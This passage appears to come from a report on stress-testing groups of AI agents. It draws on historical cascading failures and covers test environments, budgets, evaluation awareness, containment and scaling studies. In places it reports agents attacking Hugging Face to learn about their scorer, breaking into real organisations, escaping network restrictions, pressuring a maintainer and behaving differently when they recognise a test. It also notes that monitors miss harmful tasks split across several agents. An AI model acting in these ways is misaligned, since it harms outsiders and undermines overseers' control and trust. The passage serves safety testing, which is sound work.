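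TCP, the internet's transmission protocol, was designed to handle lost packets. If the sender receives no acknowledgement within a certain time, it sends the packet again. This works well when packets disappear at random. But when a link is overloaded, packets wait in a queue and their acknowledgements arrive late, so senders resend packets that are still in the queue. The duplicates lengthen the queue and delay more acknowledgements, which causes more resending. Jacobson estimated that the usual rule for setting the waiting time could cope with loads up to about 30% of a link's capacity.

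John Nagle, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, had already described this loop in a January 1984 memo and named it congestion collapse. He added that the main research network of the time did not normally suffer from it because it had plenty of spare capacity. That capacity hid the problem until traffic grew.

Jacobson could reproduce the behaviour with very few machines once he knew what to look for. He had four computers at the laboratory each send a megabyte to a partner at the university over one shared link. About 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions with the old software, compared with 89 of 8,281 with his revised software.

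The revision changed only the senders. A sender now starts slowly, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion, halves the amount of data it has in transit and then increases it a little at a time. It also waits longer after each failed attempt. Much of the internet ran TCP software descended from Berkeley's. This similarity had helped to cause the collapse, but it also meant that a single correction could reach many machines.

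### One fault in 114 telephone switches

In 1990, AT&T's long-distance network had 114 large switches, all running the same software. On 15 January, a switch in New York detected a minor fault and reset itself, which took a few seconds. During the reset, the other switches held back their calls to it. It then resumed passing on calls, and the others treated its first message as a sign that it had recovered.

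An update that AT&T had loaded about a month earlier contained a misplaced instruction. If a switch received two messages from the same neighbour within about a hundredth of a second, and was still updating its records when the second arrived, it overwrote some of its own data. It then detected the damage and reset itself. When it began sending messages again a few seconds later, those messages could trigger the same fault in its neighbours. For about nine hours, roughly half of the long-distance calls on the network failed.

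Each switch had a spare processor, which is good protection against a broken part. Both processors ran the same faulty instruction.

A rough calculation shows why a small laboratory might miss this. Suppose a recovering switch sends each neighbour one message per second on average, at random moments. The chance that a second message follows the first within a hundredth of a second is about 1%. In a laboratory with three switches, each reset causes an average of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 further resets, and the resets die out almost every time. If a switch exchanges messages with all 113 others, each reset causes an average of 113 × 0.01 = 1.13 further resets, and the resets spread. The message rate is invented, but at any such rate the average passes one once the network has enough switches.

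AT&T's engineers ended the failure by reducing message traffic between switches, so that two messages arrived close together less often. AT&T then went back to the earlier software.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their joint account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

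According to the regulators, a mutual fund company started a program at 2.32 p.m. to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Selling in proportion to volume is normally cautious, because high volume suggests there are plenty of buyers.

That afternoon, trading volume was no longer a reliable sign of how much selling the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold a position for seconds or minutes, bought many of the contracts and soon sold them on, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. All these trades counted as volume, and the selling program was set to sell 9% of volume, so it sped up. In a simplified market with no other trading, this loop sustains itself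 once each contract changes hands more than about 11 times in a minute, because 9% of 11.1 is one, so each contract sold leads the program to sell another. Nobody has shown that the real market reached that point.

At 2.45 p.m. an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for some minutes, and more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% higher or lower than moments earlier.

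CME Group, which runs the exchange, disputed the account, saying that the fund's order made up only 1.3% of the day's volume in the contract and that more than half of it went through while the price was rising. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the same market through large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. The 2010 account doesn't mention him, and economists still disagree over how much his orders contributed to the crash.

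In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun used records of individual transactions to compare the day of the crash with the three days before it. They found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, which suggests that testing programs individually could miss such failures. The study isn't entirely independent of the official account, because Kirilenko had been the CFTC's chief economist.

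Regulators responded by changing the market's rules and left the trading programs largely unchanged. From June 2010, trading in a major share paused for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, and price bands later replaced this rule.

### What the failures have in common

Four mechanisms recur, though not with equal force.

| Case | Threshold | Feedback loop | Shared resource | Similar units |
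|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Bridge | Walkers add more energy than damping removes | Sway alters steps, and the steps add to the sway | The deck | People who keep their balance in similar ways |
| Internet, 1986 | Delay outlasts the senders' timers | Delay causes duplicates, which cause delay | Links and their queues | Computers with similar TCP software |
| AT&T, 1990 | Each reset causes more than one other | A recovering switch knocks out its neighbours | Links between switches | 114 switches with the same update |
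| Flash Crash | Sellers outrun buyers willing to hold | Volume speeds up sales, and sales add volume | The pool of buyers | Fast traders who all avoid large holdings |

The shared resource mattered little at AT&T, where the messages themselves caused the failure. Similarity was weakest in the market, where firms wrote their own programs, but those programs still ended up trading the same contracts among themselves. Mixing models may therefore not be a reliable remedy, because different models under the same pressure may behave alike, as copies of one model often do.

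These four cases are also famous because they failed. Plenty of systems with thresholds, loops, shared resources and identical parts run for decades without trouble, and nobody has counted them. Testers can therefore use the list to decide where to look, but not to estimate how likely they are to find a failure.

Agents have already produced something like the internet congestion collapse of 1986. In Anthropic's job-queue run, only about one request in 20,000 got through. An engineer who had read Nagle might have asked beforehand how long an agent waits after a rejection, and whether the wait grows with repeated rejections.

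### Why a system stays failed

The New York switch recovered within seconds, but the network was disrupted for nine hours. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of failure as metastable, meaning that a trigger pushes the system into a bad state that persists after the trigger is gone.

An example like theirs uses a database that can answer 300 requests per second. If a request fails or takes too long, the client retries it once. Users make 200 requests per second, and the database keeps up. Then the connection drops for ten seconds. Every request fails and every client retries, so the load rises to 400 per second. When the connection comes back, the database can't handle that load, so it answers late and the clients keep retrying. The load stays at 400 even though the connection works again. The system can recover only if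 new requests fall below 150 per second, so that requests and retries together stay below 300.

Bronson and colleagues call the system vulnerable when it receives between 150 and 300 requests per second. It may work normally for months at that load, and it would pass every test run at 200 requests per second without a disturbance. They regard the loop that keeps the failure going as its root cause, and the trigger as secondary. This makes sense for prevention, since many different triggers can start the same loop.

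*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identifies 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports. It also classifies at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade as metastable. Retries helped sustain more than half of the 22 failures. Firms choose which incidents to publish and how to describe them, so these cases show that metastable failures are real and serious, but not how common they are.

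The historical failures differ in how they ended. Nagle noted that congestion collapse is a stable condition, and AT&T's network recovered only when engineers cut the flow of messages. A five-second pause was enough for the futures market, presumably because it broke the feedback loop. The bridge is the exception, since its sway dies down once the crowd thins out. Low and Burnton's observation about the gust of wind still fits the first half of the pattern, because a crowd above the limit could walk without causing sway until something set it off.

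It therefore matters whether someone testing a group of agents only removes the cause of a failure or also waits to see if the group recovers. In the AI Village, agents kept searching for the invented contact list even after people corrected them, while the false file remained in the shared folder. The job-queue figures don't show whether the queue would have cleared if half of the agents had left.

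### Are such accidents normal?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with complex interactions and tight coupling will have serious accidents however well people run them. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few ways to stop. When a system has both properties, small faults can combine unexpectedly, and the accident is over before anyone understands it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though he accepted that they might be rare.

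He also thought that complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses, and that an organisation can't fully have both. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In August 2015, for example, stock-market price limits of the kind brought in after the Flash Crash halted trading almost 1,300 times in one morning. Many traders blamed the halts for some of the wild prices that day, because they could no longer tell what a fund's shares were worth.

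The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at Berkeley. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers. These operations are complex, fast and dangerous, but they had far fewer accidents than Perrow's argument would suggest. The crews trained constantly, checked each other's work, reported mistakes and let even the most junior person on deck stop a landing. When the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. On this view, an organisation can shift between central and local control as conditions change, which Perrow had thought very difficult.

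Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

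It is hard to see what would settle the argument. If a complex, tightly coupled system runs for 20 years without a disaster, Perrow can say that the disaster has not happened yet, and his opponents can say that good practice is working. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has objected that aircraft carriers are a poor test because they can stop flying in bad weather, which makes them less tightly coupled than they look. Complexity and tight coupling also explain the Millennium Bridge poorly. It had few parts, and once the engineers had measured one force, they could express the limit in a one-line formula.

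Perrow's properties help a tester pick out groups of agents that deserve a long search, such as those with many shared files and permission to act without waiting. The Berkeley work suggests testing recovery too, by checking whether anyone can stop the system and whether an agent that notices something odd reports it to a person who will act. But the carriers' reliability came from years of practice with procedures that changed slowly, and few organisations that run agents have had anything like that.

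### Where agents differ

Arup could measure k in 2000 and rely on it in 2002 because people still walked the same way. An equivalent constant for agents would apply only to one model in one harness with one set of instructions. A new release may wait longer after a rejected request, or may find a way round the limit. The critical size could then rise, fall or disappear, and nobody could tell which from the old measurement. Any critical size for agents is therefore better understood as a property of a particular configuration at a particular date.

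The number of agents interacting is also less certain. Arup could count the people on the bridge, but OpenAI's testers believed that each of their agents was working alone until the Hugging Face attack showed otherwise. Unlike packets or pedestrians, agents may create new connections that turn many small systems into one large one.

Adaptation can limit a failure or make it worse. On the bridge it eventually limited the damage, because people who couldn't keep their balance stopped walking. Agents can adapt in many more ways, and in Anthropic's rewriting experiment they often agreed on a truce, which no telephone switch could have done. But they can also plan around a safeguard. The five-second pause in Chicago worked on programs that could not reason about its purpose, while an agent that understands a pause may prepare for it to end.

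Agents are easier to study in one respect, because a tester can copy them as many times as the budget allows, raise the number until something goes wrong, and then repeat the run with one feature changed. AT&T couldn't build a second national network to see what would break it, and Arup had to find 2,000 volunteers to test the Millennium Bridge. The tests have to run somewhere that a failure of the whole group of agents can't harm anyone outside it.

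## Building a test environment that is realistic and contained

A test environment is the software in which the agents run, together with everything they can reach from it. If the firm in the purchasing example wanted to test its three agents, it would need:

- the agents, each with its model, its harness and a memory that lasts between steps
- tools, such as a supplier search and a payment function
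- channels through which the agents can send messages
- shared resources, such as the supplier folder and the firm's cash
- a clock, which settles when each agent acts and how long an action takes
- a log of everything that happens
- a way to replay a run from any point in the log.

The time limits in a test environment can determine which failures appear. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents treated a fictional alien. One agent saw the symptoms, the other knew the treatments, and every character they sent used up a second. With 2,000 seconds per round, the agents kept using English. With 150 seconds, and a chance to talk freely between rounds, agents running on GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 developed compressed languages that people could not read. If messages had taken no time, a tester would probably never have seen these languages.

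When people can't read a message, the receiver's next action may be the best clue to its meaning, which is another reason to log agents' actions as well as their messages. The environment in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) also checks for lasting effects, such as changed files or completed transfers, while it is still running, because some of the evidence is lost once its services shut down.

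GlossoGen records every message and tool call, so a tester can edit a message or swap an agent at any step and replay the run from there. Because language models vary from run to run, one altered replay is weak evidence that the change affected the outcome. Suppose the buyer wrote "cleared" at step 40 and the payer later paid the wrong supplier. The tester could restart the run from step 40 20 times with the original word and 20 times with "in stock". If the payer makes the mistake 15 times in the first set and twice in the second, the wording probably contributed to the mistake.

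### Five requirements that conflict

Schmidt Sciences sets out five requirements for a multi-agent test environment:

- Scalable: it can hold a realistic number of agents, with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- High-fidelity: the agents behave like frontier agents (those running on the most capable current models).
- Externally valid: researchers can say under which real conditions its results should hold.
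- Safe and secure: researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without letting it out.
- Reproducible: different researchers can compare their methods on it.

Fidelity is how closely the agents in a test match the real ones, while external validity is how closely the test matches the world. A test that puts frontier agents in a toy market has high fidelity because it uses the real agents, but their behaviour there may be a poor guide to what would happen in a real market.

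Making a test environment more realistic often makes it less safe. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how the AI Village gives each agent its own virtual computer and lets the agents use email and Google Docs. Because the email is real, researchers don't have to judge whether a simulation is realistic enough, but the agents can also bother strangers. A sealed copy of an email system removes that risk, but the agents no longer get replies from real strangers.

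Realism also conflicts with reproducibility, because real websites change and companies retire models. A realistic story can also spoil an experiment. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues first tried an ordinary medical emergency, but the agents relied on their existing medical knowledge and had less need to consult each other, so a less realistic scenario involving an alien worked better.

Safety and reproducibility mostly go together, since a sealed environment is easier to restore to its starting state. Scale and fidelity still conflict, largely because budgets are limited.

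### Three environments in current use

| Environment | Agents | Length of a run | What it simulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic Marketplace | 100 for customers and 300 for businesses, in the larger version | One request per customer, from search to payment | A market for restaurant meals or contractors' services |
| Anthropic's game-building swarms | 10 to 80 | 12 hours | A software project with a shared forum and code repository |
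| Concordia | Set for each experiment | A series of scenes | Social situations, described in text |

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built at Microsoft with invented customers and businesses. Agents there can only search, send messages, propose orders, pay, and fetch new messages. This design makes the market safe and the experiments easy to repeat, and each one ran five times. It also rules out many failures in advance. For example, agents can't disable each other's accounts, because no action affects an account. This is a drawback for exploratory testing, because whoever writes a short list of actions also decides which failures can occur.

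Anthropic gave each agent in its swarms a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. The agents could do almost anything a programmer can, and in the related rewriting experiment they used that freedom to attack each other's work. Nobody had to anticipate those attacks and add them to a list of available actions.

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) introduced Concordia, and *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) still uses it, with an open model from 2024, to simulate laboratory experiments. Agents describe in words what they intend to do, and a "game master", which is also a language model, determines what happens. The game master can track quantities such as money and reject actions that break the rules. Agents can attempt anything, but the outcome depends on what the game master judges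 plausible, so Concordia is better suited to studying arguments and rumours than to studying software failures that depend on exact timing.

Plausibility is a weak standard for realism. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticises researchers for treating a believable transcript as evidence that a simulation is realistic, a habit it traces to the simulated towns of 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell which behaviour arises from interaction between agents and which the models reproduce from human writing.

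More controlled environments can also produce misleading findings. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Sonnet 4, but only 4% with GPT-4o. They suspect that the decline is partly due to their own design choices and may not be inherent in markets run by agents.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a tester has $3,000. Each agent takes one step a minute, and at each step its model processes about 40,000 tokens (short pieces of text), most of them instructions and history repeated from earlier steps. That makes 2.4 million tokens per agent per hour. At invented prices of $5 per million tokens for a frontier model and $0.25 for a small one, an agent costs $12 an hour with the frontier model and $0.60 with the small one.

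In general,

N × T × R = B / (q × p)

where N is the number of agents, T the hours per run, R the number of runs, B the budget, q the tokens per agent per hour and p the price per token. The right-hand side comes to 250 agent-hours for the frontier model and 5,000 for the small one. The tester can divide them up in many ways:

| Model | Agents | Hours per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5 | 50 | 1 |
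| Frontier | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Frontier | 80 | about 3 | 1 |
| Small | 10,000 | ½ | 1 |

Running five agents for two days could reveal an error that builds up slowly in memory, but not a failure that occurs only with a hundred agents. The 10,000 small agents get 30 steps each, hardly enough to start a serious task. A 12-hour run with 80 frontier agents, like Anthropic's largest, would cost $11,520 at these prices.

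The formula assumes that an agent reads the same amount however large the group is. If each of 10,000 agents wrote a 50-token message at every step and read everyone else's, each would read about 500,000 tokens per step, over 12 times what the budget allows. *CityReal* (2026), a city simulation, reports costs that rise roughly in line with the number of agents. This is possible only if each agent sees a limited part of the city. The designer has to choose which part, and that choice may determine whether a rumour or an error can spread.

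Published simulations look much cheaper than the invented example. *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026) reports that simulating 500 people for seven to ten days with GPT-4o-mini takes 700 to 900 million input tokens and costs about $130 to $200. The cost is low because the simulated people call the model so rarely. Each person accounts for under two million input tokens over the whole period, less than the purchasing agents would use in an hour. The simulation still takes several days to run.

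### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Schmidt Sciences suggests researching whether smaller models trained to imitate frontier agents could stand in for them. So far, the evidence for using such models in exploratory testing is discouraging.

A test that uses only small models can miss a failure entirely. In GlossoGen, the open models Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B never developed a language of their own, even under the conditions that produced one in the stronger models, so a test with only small models would have found nothing. But they could learn an existing language by watching others use it, so in a mixed group they might have helped spread it.

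Small models also fail in ways that larger ones may not. In the Magentic market, Qwen3-14b stopped before paying, criticised its own wrong actions while carrying them out, and bought things without clear criteria. A tester could spend days cataloguing these failures and learn little about a stronger model. Size alone is a poor guide to performance, though, because the smaller Qwen3-4b did fairly well when the search engine gave it ideal results.

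The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that groups of large models overloaded a shared resource 72.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% for small models. Other features varied between the runs, so model size may not explain the whole difference. The models are also now old.

Even a slightly older frontier model can be a bad substitute for a newer one. In Anthropic's rewriting experiment, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, unlike those with Mythos 5. In the game-building swarms, the same two models made conflicting changes and abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files.

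Replacing the agents with formulas is a more drastic way to save compute. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) fits a formula with two to 12 parameters to a few hundred or a few thousand decisions by a real model, then simulates the whole society on a laptop. This works when every agent reacts to the same signal, such as the inflation rate. The error then comes from random differences between agents and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of agents, N, halves it. When agents react to their neighbours instead, the error stops shrinking and may grow. Agents that share files and message each other are usually closer to the neighbour case.

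A more basic limitation is that a formula fitted to decisions about working and spending can't produce an agent that does something else. It may show how a known behaviour adds up across 100,000 agents, but it can't reveal a behaviour that was missing from the sample. A learned stand-in like this also generally needs retraining when the model, the prompt or the population changes, according to *APS* (2026).

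Itkin's work suggests an easy check for any environment. EconAgent, a simulated economy, had become known for reproducing Okun's law, which links unemployment to economic output. Itkin found that the law appeared even when the households followed a policy that modelled no real behaviour, because the simulation's accounting produced it. A tester who sees an alarming pattern in a group of agents can replace them with a simple rule and run the test again. If the pattern remains, the environment is probably producing it.

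Simulated people need the same scrutiny as simulated agents. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), changing only the model that played the user changed the agent's score. The most faithful simulated users tended to cost more.

It seems sensible to use small models to debug the environment and try out many configurations, and to keep enough money for frontier agents to explore on their own. A tester who uses frontier agents only to confirm what the small models found will miss every failure that small models aren't capable enough to produce.

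### Agents that recognise a test

Realism also matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Each model was scored by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three closed model families the newest model did best.

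This measures what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices on its own. Every model also tended to see transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so mixing sources carelessly can change the ranking. The transcripts are chats and work sessions, mostly in coding, so they don't show how well an agent recognises a test from inside a large group, where one agent's suspicion could reach the others through a shared forum.

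Searching traces for remarks such as "this looks like a test" will miss many cases in which a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models and found that their internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the network. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The internal difference may partly reflect the style of the prompts, but the absence of such remarks is still weak evidence that a model has not recognized a test.

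Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and co-workers, who found that adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often models took covert actions, and Knecht and co-workers, who found small effects at most on the answers of open reasoning models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes misbehaved more when Anthropic adjusted its internal activity to suppress talk of being tested. One reason for the disagreement may be that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Nayan and co-workers in which the two varied independently.

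Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Agents that recognise a test could behave better or worse than they would in real use. They may behave well because they think someone is watching, which makes a clean run less reassuring. They may also behave badly because they think nothing is at stake, so a failure found in a test might be rarer in real use. A tester can run the same configuration with stronger and weaker hints that it is a test. If the agents behave differently, she knows that recognition matters in that configuration. If they don't, it may still matter, because the weaker hints may have been enough for them to recognise the test.

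An agent that correctly believes it is in a test can still do real damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer evidently knew they were being scored.

### When a test harms people outside it

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in tests that relied on keeping each agent isolated. Anderson reports that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse cyber tasks. Weaker refusals make sense for measuring what a model can do, but with monitoring also off, little remained to limit the damage once isolation failed.

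Other testers made similar assumptions. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer, agents from separate runs also coordinated. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

The laboratories at first responded mainly by pausing work. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic halted external cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training again after another agent got past its network restrictions.

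Isolation therefore needs to be tested, like any other claim about the system. A tester can check from outside the environment whether anything one agent writes reaches another, and repeat the check during the run in case that changes. Someone also needs to be able to stop every agent at once without relying on the agents' cooperation.

Monitoring need not cost much. If each step in the $3,000 example adds 2,000 new tokens and a monitor on a frontier model reads each token once, the monitor reads 120,000 tokens per agent per hour, which costs $0.60. This adds 5% to the cost of a frontier agent but doubles the cost of a small one. Anderson recommends that the monitor use a different model from the agents, ideally from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor. The monitor should also read several agents' records together. Anderson cites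 a study by Makins and co-workers in which monitors that looked at one agent at a time missed harmful tasks that had been split among several.

Tighter containment makes a test environment less realistic. An environment with no working email, strangers or live websites is easier for agents to recognise as a test, and it can't show how agents affect people who never agreed to take part. Testers can add realistic imitations of these one at a time and repeat the isolation check after each addition. They should not connect agents to live services until a closely supervised pilot.

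## Scaling studies: adding agents until behaviour changes

Once a test environment is contained, a tester can run the same task with more and more agents and look for the group size at which behaviour changes. Arup did this with walkers on the Millennium Bridge. The method is harder to use with AI agents, mainly because adding an agent tends to change several other things at once.

### The procedure

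The tester first chooses one variable to increase. The number of agents is the usual choice. Alternatives are the running time, the variety of models and the density of connections, meaning how many of the others each agent can reach. She then does the following:

1. Keep everything else fixed, including the task, prompts, tools and models.
2. Run the task several times with a single agent. Without this baseline, she can't tell a failure of the group from a failure that any of the agents would have produced alone.
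3. Double the size each time: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. These seven sizes cover a wide range cheaply. If behaviour changes between 8 and 16, three more sizes are enough to find the exact number.
4. Repeat each size, because one run may be unusual.
5. Match the total number of tokens across sizes, so that a larger group doesn't do better or worse only because it had more to spend.
6. Plot every run as well as the average, and look for a bend in the curve or a wider spread.

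The spread across runs matters because an average can hide a split. If each of ten runs with 8 agents completes 70% of a task, and with 16 agents five runs complete 95% and five complete 45%, the average is 70% both times, even though half of the larger groups do much worse than any of the smaller ones.

### A server that saturates at ten agents

Suppose a server accepts 300 requests per second and each agent polls it 30 times per second to check whether its job can start. The server saturates at 300/30 = 10 agents.

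| Agents | Requests per second | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | 60 | 100% |
| 4 | 120 | 100% |
| 8 | 240 | 100% |
| 16 | 480 | 62.5% |
| 32 | 960 | 31% |

A test with 5 agents passes with no rejections, while a test with 20 fails half the time, even though each agent behaves the same way in both.

Retries make the failure persist, as in metastable database failures. Suppose each agent retries every failed request once, and an overloaded server replies too late for any reply to be useful. Eight agents normally send 240 requests per second, which is below the server's limit of 300. If the connection drops for ten seconds, they all start retrying and the load rises to 480, where it stays after the connection returns. The tester has to remove four agents before the load falls below 300 and the server recovers.

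A tester who only adds agents would therefore put the limit at ten. If she also briefly interrupted the connection at each size, she would find that any group of six or more can get stuck. The procedure would benefit from a seventh step, in which the tester disturbs the group, then reduces its size and notes the size at which it recovers.

The polling rate in this example comes from Anthropic's job-queue experiment, in which agents wrote background programs that polled 30 times per second, but the server's capacity is invented. At that rate, ten such programs would take a little over two hours to send the 2.4 million requests. Anthropic doesn't give the number of agents or the capacity of the queue, so we can't calculate the critical size.

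### Small teams against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams, keeping prompts, tools and total token budgets the same throughout. They tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They tried four kinds of team: agents that work independently and have their answers combined at the end, agents under a coordinator, agents that debate as equals, and a hybrid with both a coordinator and direct contact between agents.

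The results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator averaged 0.631 against 0.349 for a single agent, an improvement of 81%. In a Minecraft planning task, independent agents scored 0.170 against 0.568 for a single agent, a drop of 70%. Averaged over all results, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

The traces suggest why. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting, which was the only necessary part. In finance, the work divided naturally because one agent could follow regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed operations.

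Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They regard this as their best-supported result, but the statistical term that most directly measures it weakened when they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. The number of agents had no significant effect on its own.

Only a small part of the study varied team size directly, using two of Google's models in teams of one, three, five, seven and nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller team size when its agents debated.

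### What changes along with the number of agents

Kim and colleagues matched total tokens at about 4,800 per trial, which would leave each member of a nine-agent team with roughly 530. A decline at that size may show only that each agent had too few tokens left to reason with. Matching the total suits a buyer deciding whether a team is worth its cost. A tester looking for failures should also do some runs with a fixed token budget per agent, because a firm that adds agents will probably pay for more tokens too. If a failure appears under both budgets, a shortage of tokens is unlikely to be the cause.

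The number of links between agents also grows. If every agent can message every other, 8 agents have 28 links and 16 agents have 120. Links can affect behaviour even when the number of agents stays the same. In the study by Kim and colleagues, independent teams of three took 11.4 turns on average, and debating teams of three took 26.1. One way to separate the effect of more links from the effect of more agents is to run 16 agents twice, once with everyone connected and once with seven contacts each, as in the group of eight.

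Finally, the tester has to decide whether to scale shared resources with the number of agents. If she doubles the server's capacity whenever she doubles the number of agents, the server will never saturate, and she can see whether interactions between agents cause problems. Keeping the capacity fixed lets her find the limit that a real deployment would reach. Both are worth testing, but the results are hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

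Token use is easy to record at every group size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in groups of agents building web applications, tokens per agent fell as the groups grew to about eight agents, then rose. This doesn't show how good the software was, but testers can use such a reversal to decide which traces to read first.

### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic's game-building swarms, by contrast, ranged from 10 to 80 agents. They ran on five Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams (such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing), and a third made one agent the CEO. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves, and ran at a speed that didn't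 suit people.

Anthropic used two measures of how well the agents coordinated. One was the merge rate, the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that had become part of the main version by the end. It fell as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them, while the newer models closed most of theirs.

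Code sharing measures how far an agent works on files that others also write. For each file, Anthropic takes the proportion written by other agents, then averages over the files, giving more weight to those where the agent itself wrote more of the code. Say that an agent works on two files of 1,000 lines, and writes 900 lines of one and 100 of the other. Its score is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

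An agent that never touches a shared file scores zero on sharing. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had high merge rates but very little sharing. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and relatively high sharing. A tester who recorded only merge rates would have concluded that Opus 4.8 agents had learned to work together.

The design has some gaps. The smallest group had ten agents, so the results don't show at what group size the coordination problems begin or how a single agent would have done. Every agent ran for the full 12 hours, which gave the largest groups about eight times the computing time of the smallest. Each published figure is an average over the three prompts, so it may rest on as few as three runs.

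### Agents placed together

Most of Anthropic's other experiments put agents together in a group but did not compare groups of different sizes. They show that a failure can happen, and sometimes how often, but not how it depends on the number of agents.

| Experiment | Agents | Results compared by size? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a game | 10 to 80 | Yes |
| Managing job queues | Not stated | No |
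| Naming a code branch | 30 | No |
| Setting prices | 3 to 8 | No |
| Rewriting software in rival languages | 3 | No |
| Pooling facts for a decision | 4 | Only with a single agent |
| Spotting a liar | 1, with four scripted sources | No |

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 copies of the same model started at once, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In other experiments, several agents titled their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", and over half of a group told to make something impressive built either ray tracers (programs that draw realistic light) or compilers that can compile themselves. Agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do it, settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same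 time.

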